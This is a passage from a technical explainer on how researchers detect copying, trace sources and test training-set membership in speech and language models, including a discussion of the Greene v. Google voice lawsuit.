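Copying increases with model size and with the number of times a passage occurs in the training set, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). If the "ah" synthesizer's training set holds ten copies of Carla's 140-millisecond recording instead of one, the output rises from 120 milliseconds to 135, and with 100 copies it reaches 139.4. Each copy pulls the parameter towards the same value until the output is nearly identical to her recording. Repeated updates have a similar effect on a passage in a large network, although the network has enough parameters to reproduce that passage without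 changing its other outputs as much.

In the largest of the three training sets, the first 50 tokens of a long copied passage typically occurred 18 to 71 times, depending on the model's input. But a passage doesn't have to be repeated in the training data to be copied. When Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that occurred once, 6.6% of one model's unprompted outputs still contained a long copy.

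### Near-copies in images and sound

Two texts can be checked for an exact match by comparing their tokens, but sound has no such natural test. Delaying a 100-hertz tone by 5 milliseconds reverses the sign of every sample, yet the tone sounds the same. Compression, a change of volume or a little noise also changes nearly every sample but little that a listener would notice.

Researchers therefore borrowed a definition from work on images. Let e(x) be a list of numbers that describes clip x, and let d be the distance between two such lists. An output y counts as a copy if

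min over all training clips x of d(e(y), e(x)) < δ

where δ is a threshold that someone has to choose. *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024) traces this approach to Carlini and colleagues' work on images, and cites an early study that found replication in at least 1.88% of images from Stable Diffusion. Such a rate depends on both e and δ. A loose threshold counts two different performances of the same tune as copies, and a strict one misses a copy with a different echo.

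The choice of e matters because a network that sorts sounds by their general character may place two different dog barks close together. *Generation or Replication* (2023) tested this with TANGO, a system that generates sounds from text descriptions. The study shrank the training set until memorization was very likely, so that there would be copies to find. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), copying increased as the training set shrank, and comparing mel spectrograms detected copies more reliably than searching with such a network.

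Two audits of audio generators found no copied training data, but they may have missed some. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) describes a sound generator whose developers used a network called CLAP to find the outputs closest to the training data, then listened to the 50 closest. They heard no copies, whether they prompted the generator with descriptions of repeated training clips or with 11,000 random descriptions from the training set. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) reports a similar check. Its developers found 5,566 repeated recordings in the training set, generated music from their descriptions and heard no copies among the closest matches. Testing repeated recordings was sensible because they are the most likely to be copied. But the developers might not have listened to a near-copy if CLAP didn't rank it among the closest matches.

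Other audits did find copies. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) reports that MusicGen's developers found it had memorized some training music exactly and some in part. According to the tutorial, few developers publish such measurements, so there is no reliable overall memorization rate for music.

These audits cover music and general sounds, but the test for text carries over fairly directly to a speech synthesizer such as VALL-E, which continues a series of codes. One could give it the first three seconds of a training recording, with the full transcript, and check whether it generates the rest. Requiring an exact match would be too strict. VALL-E uses 75 time steps per second, so even if it gave the recording's first code at every step a probability of 90%, it would reproduce one second of those codes only 0.04% of the time, and many of its other attempts might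 sound the same as the recording.

If a speech model is given a transcript and a clip of the speaker's voice, its output would match the words and voice of a training recording even without copying, because the transcript and the clip supply them. A matching detail that neither supplies, such as an odd pause or a door closing in the background at the same moment, would be better evidence of copying. Recordings by the same speaker that the developers had kept out of the training set would be the natural controls.

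### Searching the training set for an output

Extraction starts from a known example and looks for it in the output. One can also start from the output and search the training set for matching passages. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that does this, searching trillions of tokens within a few seconds.

It can do this because of a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that begin there. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so a list with a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons. The search works as follows:

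1. Split the output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training text.
3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it doesn't break up a word.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.
5. Keep the runs made of the rarest tokens, and retrieve documents that contain them.

In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the output is a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, and one matching run is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". For a 200-token output, Barmina and colleagues' version of the procedure would keep the ten rarest runs and fetch up to ten documents for each. They tested it on 360 texts from the training sets. It found every text and returned the source document for all but three, each of which occurred in more than ten documents.

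So the search reliably shows where a passage occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the matches as memorized content, which is too strong. The prompts that Barmina and colleagues used did not occur whole in the training sets, but they shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with them on average, and in one case a run of 49. Any ordinary sentence can be expected to match a few words. Ai2's Hannaneh Hajishirzi told GeekWire that the researchers would not call a matching document the cause of an output, although she found a connection intuitive.

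Even a long match may point to the wrong document. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce passages from four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had very probably learned them from other documents.

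When a passage occurs in fifty training documents, the search also can't identify which one the model learned it from, and there may be no single source. With unit selection, by contrast, the path identifies the file the program copied, even if another file contains an identical sound.

Chatbots that look up web pages and link to them have a related problem. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* points out that such a system can draw on many sources, in training and while answering, but list only one that supports the answer.

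### Ranking sources when the wording differs

Exact search fails when a model paraphrases a fact. Microsoft's *DataDignity*, the benchmark with 3,537 invented articles, tests whether other methods can find the source. The researchers wrote five questions for each article and collected answers from nine language models trained on the articles. They also asked each question in four altered forms. The table gives the percentage of answers for which a valid source ranked among the top ten documents.

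| Form of the question | Best search method | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Microsoft's page for *DataDignity* reports an average of 35.0% for the best of seven search methods. The full paper compares eleven methods, and the best averages 37.3%. A method that looks for shared strings of text scored 0.1% or less with both models in the paper's detailed comparison, because a short answer shares very little text with a whole article.

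The trained ranker is a small neural network that converts answers and documents into lists of numbers. It learns to place an answer close to its true source and far from other documents, including the benchmark's decoys. SteerFuse needs no such training. It averages the language model's internal activations as the model processes an article, measures how well this average points towards the words of the answer, and combines the result with ordinary text similarity. The combination scored on average only 2.0 points higher than the better of the two measures alone.

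The ranker's lead is large, but it was trained on other articles from the same collection, and it chose among thousands of documents instead of billions. The language models were also trained on several versions of each article, including paraphrases. The test accepts any valid version as correct, so it can't show which one the model learned the fact from. *DataDignity* itself says that a high rank is evidence of support, not proof of what caused the answer.

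### When nothing matches

Small changes can hide a copied passage from a search for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. If "total = price * count" becomes "sum = cost * n", the program does the same thing but shares almost no unbroken text with the original. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top.

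Generated fiction can closely resemble its source without copying its wording. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote about the same characters in the same scene, with a pale shape among the trees, but no passage met their standard for copying, so the recovered share was 0%. That result is correct for a measure of copied wording, even though readers would not consider the scene original.

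A failed extraction is equally weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized something. Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% when given 800. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of *Harry Potter* because it refused to continue, so the test didn't show whether it had memorized the second chapter.

Developers can also reduce copying without removing what the model has memorized. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a method that steers a sound generator away from training examples while it generates. The outputs contain fewer copies, but the model's parameters do not change, so someone who ran the model without the guidance could still produce the copies.

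Finally, a search can cover only the data that the searcher has. Barmina and colleagues could not include most downloadable models in their study because the developers had not released the training sets. If a commercial synthesizer was trained on undisclosed recordings, its output may still copy them even when an outsider finds no match in public audio.

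## Testing whether a recording or a voice was in the training set

Training on a recording can make a model fit it unusually well, even if the model never reproduces it. Membership inference looks for this effect. An auditor scores how well the model fits the recording, compares the score with those of recordings known to be outside the training set, and chooses a threshold above which a recording counts as a member.

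### Thresholds and false alarms

Suppose an auditor scores five recordings from a synthesizer's training set and five that were not in it. A higher score means a closer fit. The scores in this example are invented.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Not in the training set | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the test flags three of the five members, so its detection rate is 60%. It also flags one of the five non-members, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.78 removes the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 40%.

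The AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Here the member scores higher in 19 of the 25 possible member and non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5. Because the AUC covers every threshold, including those with far too many false alarms to support an accusation, researchers also report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

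These tests work only if the model has memorized something about its training examples. The "ah" synthesizer fits Dev's vowel as well as Ben's, so any threshold that identified Ben as a training speaker would also wrongly identify Dev, and a strict threshold would miss Ana and Carla. A large network has enough parameters to fit its training recordings more closely than similar new ones, and a test can look for that difference.

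### A test for fine-tuned synthesizers

In September 2026, Cai and colleagues presented the first membership test designed for modern speech synthesizers that needs only their audio output. They tested it on three synthesizers (CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2) that they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller collection of recordings. The recordings came from two public collections of English speech. VCTK has 110 speakers, and the other has 120 speakers of six regional varieties of British and Irish English. They took 50 speakers from each collection, fine-tuned the synthesizers on 3,000 or 5,000 recordings by some of them, and kept the other speakers as non-members.

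The test has two versions. The speaker-level version checks whether any of a person's recordings were in the fine-tuning data, and the record-level version checks for one particular recording. In both, the auditor sends the synthesizer a text and a reference clip, then compares the result with real speech. Cai and colleagues tried five kinds of query:

- Recitation: the whole recording as the clip, and its full transcript as the text.
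- Continuation: the first part of the recording, and the transcript of the rest.
- Partial reference: a section of the recording, and the transcript of that section.
- Altered audio: a degraded copy of the recording, and the full transcript.
- Altered text: the whole recording, and a transcript in which similar-sounding words replace some of the originals.

Recitation worked best. On CosyVoice2 fine-tuned on VCTK, its record-level AUC was 0.896, compared with 0.837 for altered text and 0.690 to 0.746 for the other three.

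The auditor can give the synthesizer the recording being tested, even though a cloning system can copy much of a voice from the clip. The auditor treats members and non-members alike, so only the difference between them matters. Supplying the full clip made the output more similar to the original in both groups and roughly doubled the gap between them.

The speaker-level test works as follows:

1. Collect a few recordings of the person, which need not be ones from the training set. The main experiments used three.
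2. Have the synthesizer recite each of them, five times with different random seeds.
3. Join the generated clips end to end, and do the same with the real ones.
4. Use a speaker encoder to measure how similar the voices in the two long clips are.

The record-level test has to find traces of one performance, such as the exact position of a pause. A speaker encoder discards most such details. Cai and colleagues therefore used WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of speech, to describe the original and the recitation in short time steps. A program then stretched and compressed the recitation until its sounds lined up with the original's, and a small neural network turned the similarities at each time step into one score. Without alignment, the test did little better than guessing. Correcting only for a constant delay gave an AUC of 0.807.

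The small network has to learn from cases with known answers. To get them, the auditor builds a shadow model, which is a copy of the same public base model fine-tuned on other people's recordings.

The speaker-level AUC was above 0.80 for every combination of synthesizer and collection, and nearly perfect for CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS on the regional accents. XTTS-v2 was the hardest to test at this level, with 0.841 on VCTK. The record-level AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The detection rates show a much larger difference between the two versions:

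| CosyVoice2 fine-tuned on VCTK | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker level | 0.980 | 85.3% |
| Record level | 0.896 | 28.1% |

When the record-level test is set to give few false alarms, it misses nearly three quarters of the recordings the developer used. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that the developer didn't use a recording, though a positive result is useful evidence of use.

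The record-level test might have been detecting speakers whose voices were in the fine-tuning data, rather than individual recordings. To check this, Cai and colleagues took all the non-member recordings from speakers who had other recordings in that data, and the test still worked about as well at low false-positive rates. It worked better on longer recordings and on those with little silence. The AUC was 0.943 when silence took up at most 20% of the recording and 0.748 when it took up more than 60%.

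The two kinds of evidence also came from different parts of CosyVoice2. Fine-tuning only the network that turns codes into spectrograms left the speaker-level test nearly perfect but lowered the record-level AUC to 0.685. When only the language model that generates the codes was fine-tuned, the record-level test did better, with an AUC of 0.818 compared with 0.728 for the speaker-level test. If a developer adapted just one part, one test could therefore miss training data that the other detected.

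### What the auditor must already have

An auditor needs a few recordings of the person, transcripts of those recordings, and a synthesizer that accepts any text and any reference clip to run the speaker-level test. More recordings help, and the AUC approached 1 with seven to nine recordings. The record-level test also requires the exact recording and knowledge of which public model the developer started from. If a company built its model from scratch and never released it, an outsider has no base model to copy.

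Both tests also need a threshold, and setting a reliable one requires scores for people or recordings known to be absent from the same model's training data. Cai and colleagues knew who was absent because they did the fine-tuning themselves. An outsider could recruit volunteers who have never published a recording, but their accents and recording quality would have to match those of the person being tested. Otherwise the test might detect a difference in microphones instead of membership in the training data.

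*AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, language models that listen to a recording and answer in text. Developers train these models on recordings paired with questions and answers, which the owner of a recording usually can't see. The experiment used 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos published after January 1, 2026, and three models released before that date, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on the recordings before fine-tuning. Existing tests did little better than guessing. AudioTrace has the model write and answer its own questions about a recording, then measures its confidence in the answers. This raised the AUC to 0.60, and higher still with heavier fine-tuning. Tests that used the real training questions and answers did much better.

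An auditor of a speech synthesizer has an advantage here, because the text paired with a recording is normally its transcript, which the auditor can write down by listening.

An AUC of 0.60 is of little use for a single recording, but a broadcaster may own hundreds and could average their scores. If the developer used either all of the recordings or none, the scores follow a bell curve and their errors are independent, averaging 25 scores would raise the AUC to about 0.90, and averaging 100 would raise it to 0.99. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same voice, studio and microphone could push all of one person's scores up or down together. The real gain would therefore be smaller.

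### Fine-tuning is the easier case

The results for synthesizers apply only to fine-tuning. The 5,000 recordings from VCTK total about five hours of speech, and a developer usually trains on such a small collection several times. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, may involve millions of hours. A "non-member" in Cai and colleagues' experiments is a speaker who isn't in the fine-tuning data, even if the base model was pretrained on that person's speech.

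Experience with text suggests that pretraining data is much harder to detect than fine-tuning data. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that membership tests largely fail on pretraining data because a language model is typically trained on each passage only once. A test might therefore give a clear answer to an actor who suspects that a company fine-tuned a synthesizer on her studio sessions, but probably not to an audiobook narrator who wonders whether his recordings are among the 6.2 million hours used to train ZONOS2.

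### Resemblance without membership

A cloning system can imitate people it never trained on, as VALL-E did with 108 speakers. Training on a person's voice may add little to the resemblance. When Cai and colleagues had CosyVoice2 imitate VCTK speakers, the average similarity to the real voice was only 0.041 higher for men in the fine-tuning data than for men outside it, and 0.034 higher for women. They could detect such a small gap because they treated many speakers the same way and knew which ones were in the data. A single similarity score would not reveal that gap.

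Cloning systems can imitate voices they never trained on, so a matching voice doesn't prove that a person's recordings were in the training set. Research on removing speakers from these systems starts from this fact, and it also shows that a system can fail to match a voice it did train on. The synthesizer in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* learned to answer a chosen person's clips with random voices, so it no longer sounds like that person even though their recordings were in its training data.

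Membership tests can also mistake a model's own output for training data, as Floros and colleagues found. *MGI* (2026), another study of image generators, found that existing tests make this mistake systematically, and that methods for recognizing generated images often label real training images as generated. In the "ah" synthesizer, a generated vowel of 120 milliseconds has an error of zero, which is lower than the error for Ana's or Carla's recording, so a test based on error would rank it as more likely to be in the training set than either recording. *MGI* proposes a method that separates training images from generated ones by combining signals from different parts of an image generator, but it requires access to the model's internals.

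The same confusion could arise with speech. Suppose an auditor gathers clips of a well-known presenter from the internet, and some are imitations made by the synthesizer under test. Those imitations may score highly even if the synthesizer never trained on recordings of the presenter. The auditor would need to know where each clip came from before testing it.

### When the developer has a reason to hide

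Researchers usually test these methods assuming that developers aren't trying to evade them. Ertan and colleagues instead considered a lawsuit with a prosecutor who can query the model, a judge who can't see the training data, and an accused developer who may have reworded the texts before training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on texts from five sources, and fine-tuned others on versions paraphrased by language models. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five sources for membership tests that used the original texts.

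| Training text | Average of eight tests | Best test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Reworded | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Reworded, with names, numbers and dates removed | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 |

The best test compares how well the model and a second model fit a text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 12% to 20% of the texts when the model was trained on the originals, but only 3% to 8% when the developer reworded them before training. The developer lost little by rewording, since models trained on the reworded texts answered questions about the material at least as well, on average, as those trained on the originals.

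These figures come from fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. When Ertan and colleagues adjusted all the parameters, the tests still reached an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 after rewording. They argue that this is not good enough for a court, because rewording shifts the scores, which makes any fixed threshold unreliable. This is a fair objection to using a score as proof, but a test with an AUC of 0.8 may still help an investigator decide where to look.

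If a developer trained only on the reworded version, the tests were right in one sense, because the original text was not in the training set. But the developer still used the work, which is what its owner wants to know.

Ertan and colleagues studied only text. A speech developer might similarly change the speed, pitch or background of recordings before training, and nobody appears to have measured how much this would weaken a record-level test. Cai and colleagues tested other defences. Adding noise to the auditor's clip or cutting it in half did not stop the test, and ending the fine-tuning early only weakened it. Differentially private training, which limits the effect of each example and adds random noise to the updates, lowered the AUC at both levels to between 0.52 and 0.54, usually with some loss of speech quality. A developer could therefore train on a recording in a way that these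 tests would almost never detect.

### How rare members are

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags if very few of them were in the training set. As an illustration, suppose that a test detects 80% of members, wrongly flags 5% of non-members, and is applied to 100,000 people, of whom one in 1,000 was in the training set. It flags 80 of the 100 members and 4,995 of the 99,900 non-members. The chance that a flagged person is really a member is

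80 / (80 + 4,995) ≈ 1.6%

The positive result makes membership about 16 times as likely as before, but membership was very unlikely to begin with. The next table repeats the calculation for different starting probabilities, which are again only illustrations, and adds the two detection rates measured on CosyVoice2.

| Test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 5% false positives | 1.6% | 13.9% | 94.1% |
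| Record level: 28.1% detection, 1% false positives | 2.7% | 22.1% | 96.6% |
| Speaker level: 85.3% detection, 1% false positives | 7.9% | 46.3% | 98.8% |

The record-level test detects far fewer members than the invented test in the first row, but its positive results are stronger evidence because it raises fewer false alarms.

The starting probability has to come from other evidence, such as a contract or the developer's known sources of audio. If someone takes the test because a synthetic voice sounds like theirs, a speaker encoder will probably rate the voices as similar too. That result largely repeats the observation that led to the test, so counting both would overstate the evidence.

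### Greene v. Google

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition* on NPR, the American public radio network, for nearly a decade. In the autumn of 2024, a former colleague emailed him to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts, and the colleague was asking because the male host sounded like Greene.

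Greene sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a California state court on January 23, 2026. In his *Complaint*, Greene (2026) brings two claims for violation of his right of publicity, which protects a person's identity against unauthorized commercial use, and one each for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. He alleges that Google trained on recordings of his voice, arguing mainly that the host could not have his voice and mannerisms unless they were in the training data.

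That argument fails for the same reason that Dev's vowel isn't evidence of a recording of Dev. The vowel could have come from another person with a similar voice, or from a synthesizer trained on neither of them.

The complaint also cites a comparison by a voice-recognition company of the host with recordings from *Morning Edition* and Greene's current program, *Left, Right & Center*. The company reported a confidence rating of 53% to 60%, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google had used his voice in training. On that scale, however, anything above 50% counts as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. The rating therefore measures how alike the voices are, not the probability that Greene was in the training set. The company's chief executive went further and gave a confident opinion that the model had trained on Greene's voice.

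Other NPR hosts' voices showed little or no similarity to the artificial one, which suggests that the match is not just due to a public radio style. But the complaint leaves out the comparisons that would help show whether Greene's recordings were in the training set. Many other men have voices like his, and the complaint includes no figure for how often one of them would score above 50%. It also includes no scores for synthetic voices from models known not to have trained on the person they resemble. VALL-E's imitations of people it had never trained on show that a fairly close likeness is possible without membership in the training set.

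According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Google says it paid a professional actor for the voice. This could be true even if Greene's recordings were in the training data. Google might have pretrained a synthesizer on a large collection of podcasts that included Greene's, then fine-tuned it on the actor's recordings. Greene has spent decades on the air and some developers collect podcasts automatically, so it would not be surprising to find him in such a collection, even if the host sounded nothing like him. In that case, Greene's recordings might have had almost no influence on the host's voice.

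On March 2, Google (2026) moved the case to federal court without admitting any facts, arguing that all four claims concerned the copying of sound recordings and so fell under federal copyright law. Greene replied that his claims concerned the use of his voice, and asked the federal court to send the case back to state court.

Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with Greene on July 23 in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He found that the claims rest on what NotebookLM produces, not on what went into it. Copyright can protect a recorded performance, but it does not cover a voice, which is not fixed in any recording. Greene's law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, believes the decision is among the first of its kind for AI.

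Breyer compared the case to one that the singer Bette Midler brought against Ford, decided on appeal in 1988. The defendants had a license for the song but hired another singer and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. Proof that the host's voice came from the actor would undermine Greene's account of the training, but by Breyer's comparison he could still have a claim if Google had chosen or directed the actor to sound like him. As in the Berlin case about the German voice of Bruce Willis, a person may be able to win without proving that their voice was in the training set. Such proof matters more to the narrators who allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI systems.

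Back in the state court, Google filed a demurrer, an objection that a complaint makes no valid claim even if the facts it alleges are true. The judge overruled it, as Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* on October 29. The lawsuit can therefore continue, but such a ruling does not decide whether Google trained on Greene's recordings or imitated his voice.

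### Records that would settle the dispute

The speaker-level test would be hard for Greene to use on NotebookLM from outside. It requires a system that accepts a reference clip, whereas NotebookLM's hosts have preset voices. Google's own records would provide better evidence, and different records would answer different parts of the dispute:

- The actor's contract, dated session recordings and finished voice files would show whether the actor supplied the host's voice. An expert could compare the host with both the actor and Greene.
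- The casting instructions, and any messages about which voice to choose, would show whether Google wanted someone who sounded like Greene.
- A list of the files used in every stage of training, including for borrowed components, would show whether his recordings were present. It would have to identify the exact version of the model behind the host.
- The settings for the host would show whether the system used a reference clip and whose voice was in it.

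The training list should be searched by sound as well as by name, because an automatically collected podcast may not be labeled with the presenter's name and may have been cut or re-uploaded. A complete list without any of Greene's recordings would settle the membership question in Google's favor. If his recordings were on the list, Greene would have proved membership, but he would still need other evidence that they shaped the host's voice.

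*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, provides some precedent for relying on records. According to Ertan and colleagues, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, and did not consider any technical analysis of the model's behavior.

If the files no longer exist, a court could ask an expert to run a record-level test on the underlying model. Episodes that Greene recorded after the model's training ended would make good controls, since they have the same speaker and could not have been in the training set. The expert would still have to rule out other differences between the old and new episodes, such as a change of studio. Testing the host's original voice would also require a saved copy of the model from 2024, because a later version may have been trained on different data.

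## Generators designed to keep a record of their sources

A dispute like Greene's would be easier to settle if the synthesizer had logged its sources as it generated the speech. A few systems can keep such a log because they have partly returned to building outputs from stored pieces. Some developers instead train the model to put identifying marks in its output, or keep records outside the model.

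### Speech built from borrowed frames

Voice conversion takes a recording of one person and changes the voice to someone else's while keeping the words. Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper (2023), in *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors*, describe a system called kNN-VC that does this mostly by looking things up:

1. WavLM, the speech network that Cai and colleagues used in their record-level test, turns the input speech into frames. Each frame is a list of 1,024 numbers that describes 20 milliseconds.
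2. WavLM does the same for several minutes of reference recordings of the target speaker.
3. For each input frame, the program finds the four most similar reference frames and averages them.
4. A neural vocoder turns the averages into sound.

Baas and colleagues note that this method can be seen as a form of unit selection. The program can log the file and time of every reference frame it uses, or 200 entries per second of speech. The 0.29 seconds of "sun" that took two copying instructions in unit selection would take about 60 entries with this method.

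A generator that averages the closest reference frames can also measure the effect of deleting a recording by searching again, without retraining. Suppose the five reference frames closest to an input frame come from five different recordings, and the first number in each, from closest to farthest, is 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The first number in the output frame is the average of the closest four, 0.4, of which the frame with 0.6 supplies 0.15. If someone deletes that frame's recording, the fifth frame takes its place and the average rises by 0.075 to 0.475. A frame's share of the output, here 0.15, can therefore differ from its influence, measured by how much the output changes when its recording is deleted.

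The log records only which frames were chosen. WavLM also uses the surrounding speech to compute each frame, so a frame logged at 2.40 seconds may contain traces of what the speaker said before or after. The vocoder's parameters, which the log does not cover, come from other people's audiobook recordings.

The vocoder's parameters convert numbers into sound and also repair bad joins between frames. Frames from different moments often fit together badly, so Baas and colleagues rebuilt each training recording from frames of the same speaker's other recordings, then trained the vocoder to produce the original sound from the rebuilt version. This made the converted speech clearer, but the way the vocoder repairs a bad join now depends on its training recordings, and a reader can't tell from the log which ones.

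With about eight minutes of reference speech, kNN-VC lost little quality. Listeners rated its naturalness 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for real recordings and 4.07 for FreeVC, a conventional neural converter. They also rated its voices as more similar to the target speaker's, at 2.91 out of 4 compared with 2.38 for FreeVC. Five minutes worked almost as well. With less than 30 seconds, conventional systems did better because such a short recording lacks many of the sounds needed for a new sentence.

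According to *Training-Free Voice Conversion with Factorized Optimal Transport* (2025), kNN-VC also tends to carry over the pronunciation of the reference language when the two speakers' languages differ. The log would at least show where the accent came from, since every entry would point to speech in the reference language.

*One-Step Voice Conversion by Learning kNN Transport in WavLM Space* (Selitskiy and Millard, 2026) trains a network to imitate kNN matching, with the aim of getting clearer speech from short recordings. In the paper's tests, a speech recognizer got about 50% of the words wrong with kNN matching and 23% with the network. But similarity to the target voice fell from 0.48 to about 0.30, on a scale where two recordings of the same person score about 0.7. Similarity to the input speaker rose from 0.18 to 0.55, so the result was closer to the voice it was meant to replace.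 The network also produces no list of frames to log, because matching happens only when its training data is prepared.

*LinearVC* (2025) describes a method between these two. It calculates a single matrix from matched frames and applies it to every input frame, so each output frame depends on all the matches together.

### Text models that look up passages

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model use text stored outside its parameters. A program searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The program can log every passage it supplies, much as a speech service can store a reference clip.

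Creative Commons describes two ways of linking a generated answer to its source passages. The Citations feature of Anthropic's Claude splits documents into numbered chunks and copies quotations from them into the answer, so a quotation is as traceable as a recorded unit in unit selection. Pleias-RAG models generate the quotation along with the rest of the answer. This method is more flexible, but the quotation may not match the source exactly.

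When a model quotes a source, the words around the quotation still come from its trained parameters, and a fact it cites to a source may too. Suppose a model receives a page about the moon, answers that the moon is 3,475 kilometers across and cites the page. If it gives the same answer without the page, the page supports the answer but wasn't needed to produce it. This check takes one more run of the model and no retraining.

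As with duplicate recordings, the check misses the influence of two pages if either alone is enough for a correct answer. OpenMined, which develops ways to control how AI systems use data, is experimenting with Shapley values. These average a page's contribution over every possible order of adding the pages. Here, the first page added corrects the answer and scores 1, and the second scores 0, so each page averages one half.

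Trying every combination of many passages would take far too many runs. ContextCite instead tests random subsets, and AttriBoT removes large blocks first, then examines smaller pieces. These methods take much less computation than retraining, but they measure the influence of the supplied passages, not of the training set. Services also don't always show the sources they have. Creative Commons cites a study in which leading models with web search gave no source in more than 30% of their responses.

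### Language models with a built-in trace

Guide Labs says it can trace any token generated by *Steerling-8B* (2026), its language model with 8 billion parameters, to concepts that people understand and to the training data that "drove the output".

The trace to concepts is exact. Before Steerling chooses a token, it calculates a score for every possible one:

score of token y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

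Here kᵢ is the strength of one of about 33,000 labelled concepts, and Kᵢ is the list of numbers that represents it. The u's and U's are the strengths and lists for about 100,000 concepts that the model learned during training. W_y is the list for token y, and ε is whatever the concepts leave out. On text outside the training set, the concepts supplied over 84% of the contributions to the scores.

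But each concept Kᵢ consists of parameters and, like other parameters, combines the effects of many training passages. To find the passages themselves, Steerling's developers use a search. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an index of about 11 billion passages from the training set, each summarized as 1,024 numbers by a separate network. Compression reduces the index from about 45 terabytes at full precision to 808 gigabytes.

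A match in this index means that two texts are similar according to the separate network. A search for a sentence would return the same passages whether a person or Steerling wrote it. The index is therefore useful for finding documents that support an output, but it does not record how those documents changed Steerling's parameters.

The developers tested the index by searching for 1,000 passages it already contained. The right passage was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time, so the compression does little harm to retrieval. The result is not evidence that the retrieved passages caused an output, which only a removal test could show.

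Such an index would be practical for speech. At 64 bytes per five seconds of audio, an index of ZONOS2's training data would take just under 300 gigabytes. It could quickly find recordings that resemble an output, but resemblance would be no better as evidence of influence than it is now.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom work at Guide Labs, connect the score more closely to training examples in *Prototype Language Models* (2026). Their model, PRISM, uses prototypes instead of concepts. A prototype is a list of numbers that training moves closer to the model's internal states for real pieces of text. Each prediction combines a few prototypes and a remainder. Suppose the model is completing "it can be fixed with a little", and two prototypes add 4 and 3 to the score for "glue" while the remainder adds 2. One can then look up the training passages closest to those two prototypes.

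PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters either beat ordinary models of the same size on standard tests or scored at most 2.5 percentage points lower on average. Ley and colleagues also report that attribution with prototypes is about 500 times faster than standard gradient methods that use the same amount of memory.

The attribution is fast, but it doesn't identify which training passages caused a prediction. A prototype is the centre of a cluster, and the passages closest to it after training aren't necessarily the ones that moved it there. The rest of the network, which determines the prototypes for each prediction, is an ordinary network trained on all the text. Switching off a prototype can suppress an unwanted behavior, but it doesn't remove the influence of any particular passage. The diffusion ensembles could remove a source by switching off components because each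 component was trained only on known sources.

### Marks that pass from the training data to the output

Yang and colleagues designed DualMark to make a dataset's mark reappear in whatever a model generates. They took 1,000 music clips in ten genres and treated each genre as a separate data source. To each clip's mel spectrogram they added a faint pattern encoding seven bits for the model and seven for the genre. They then fine-tuned AudioLDM, a diffusion model for sound, on the marked clips and used a decoder to read the marks in its output.

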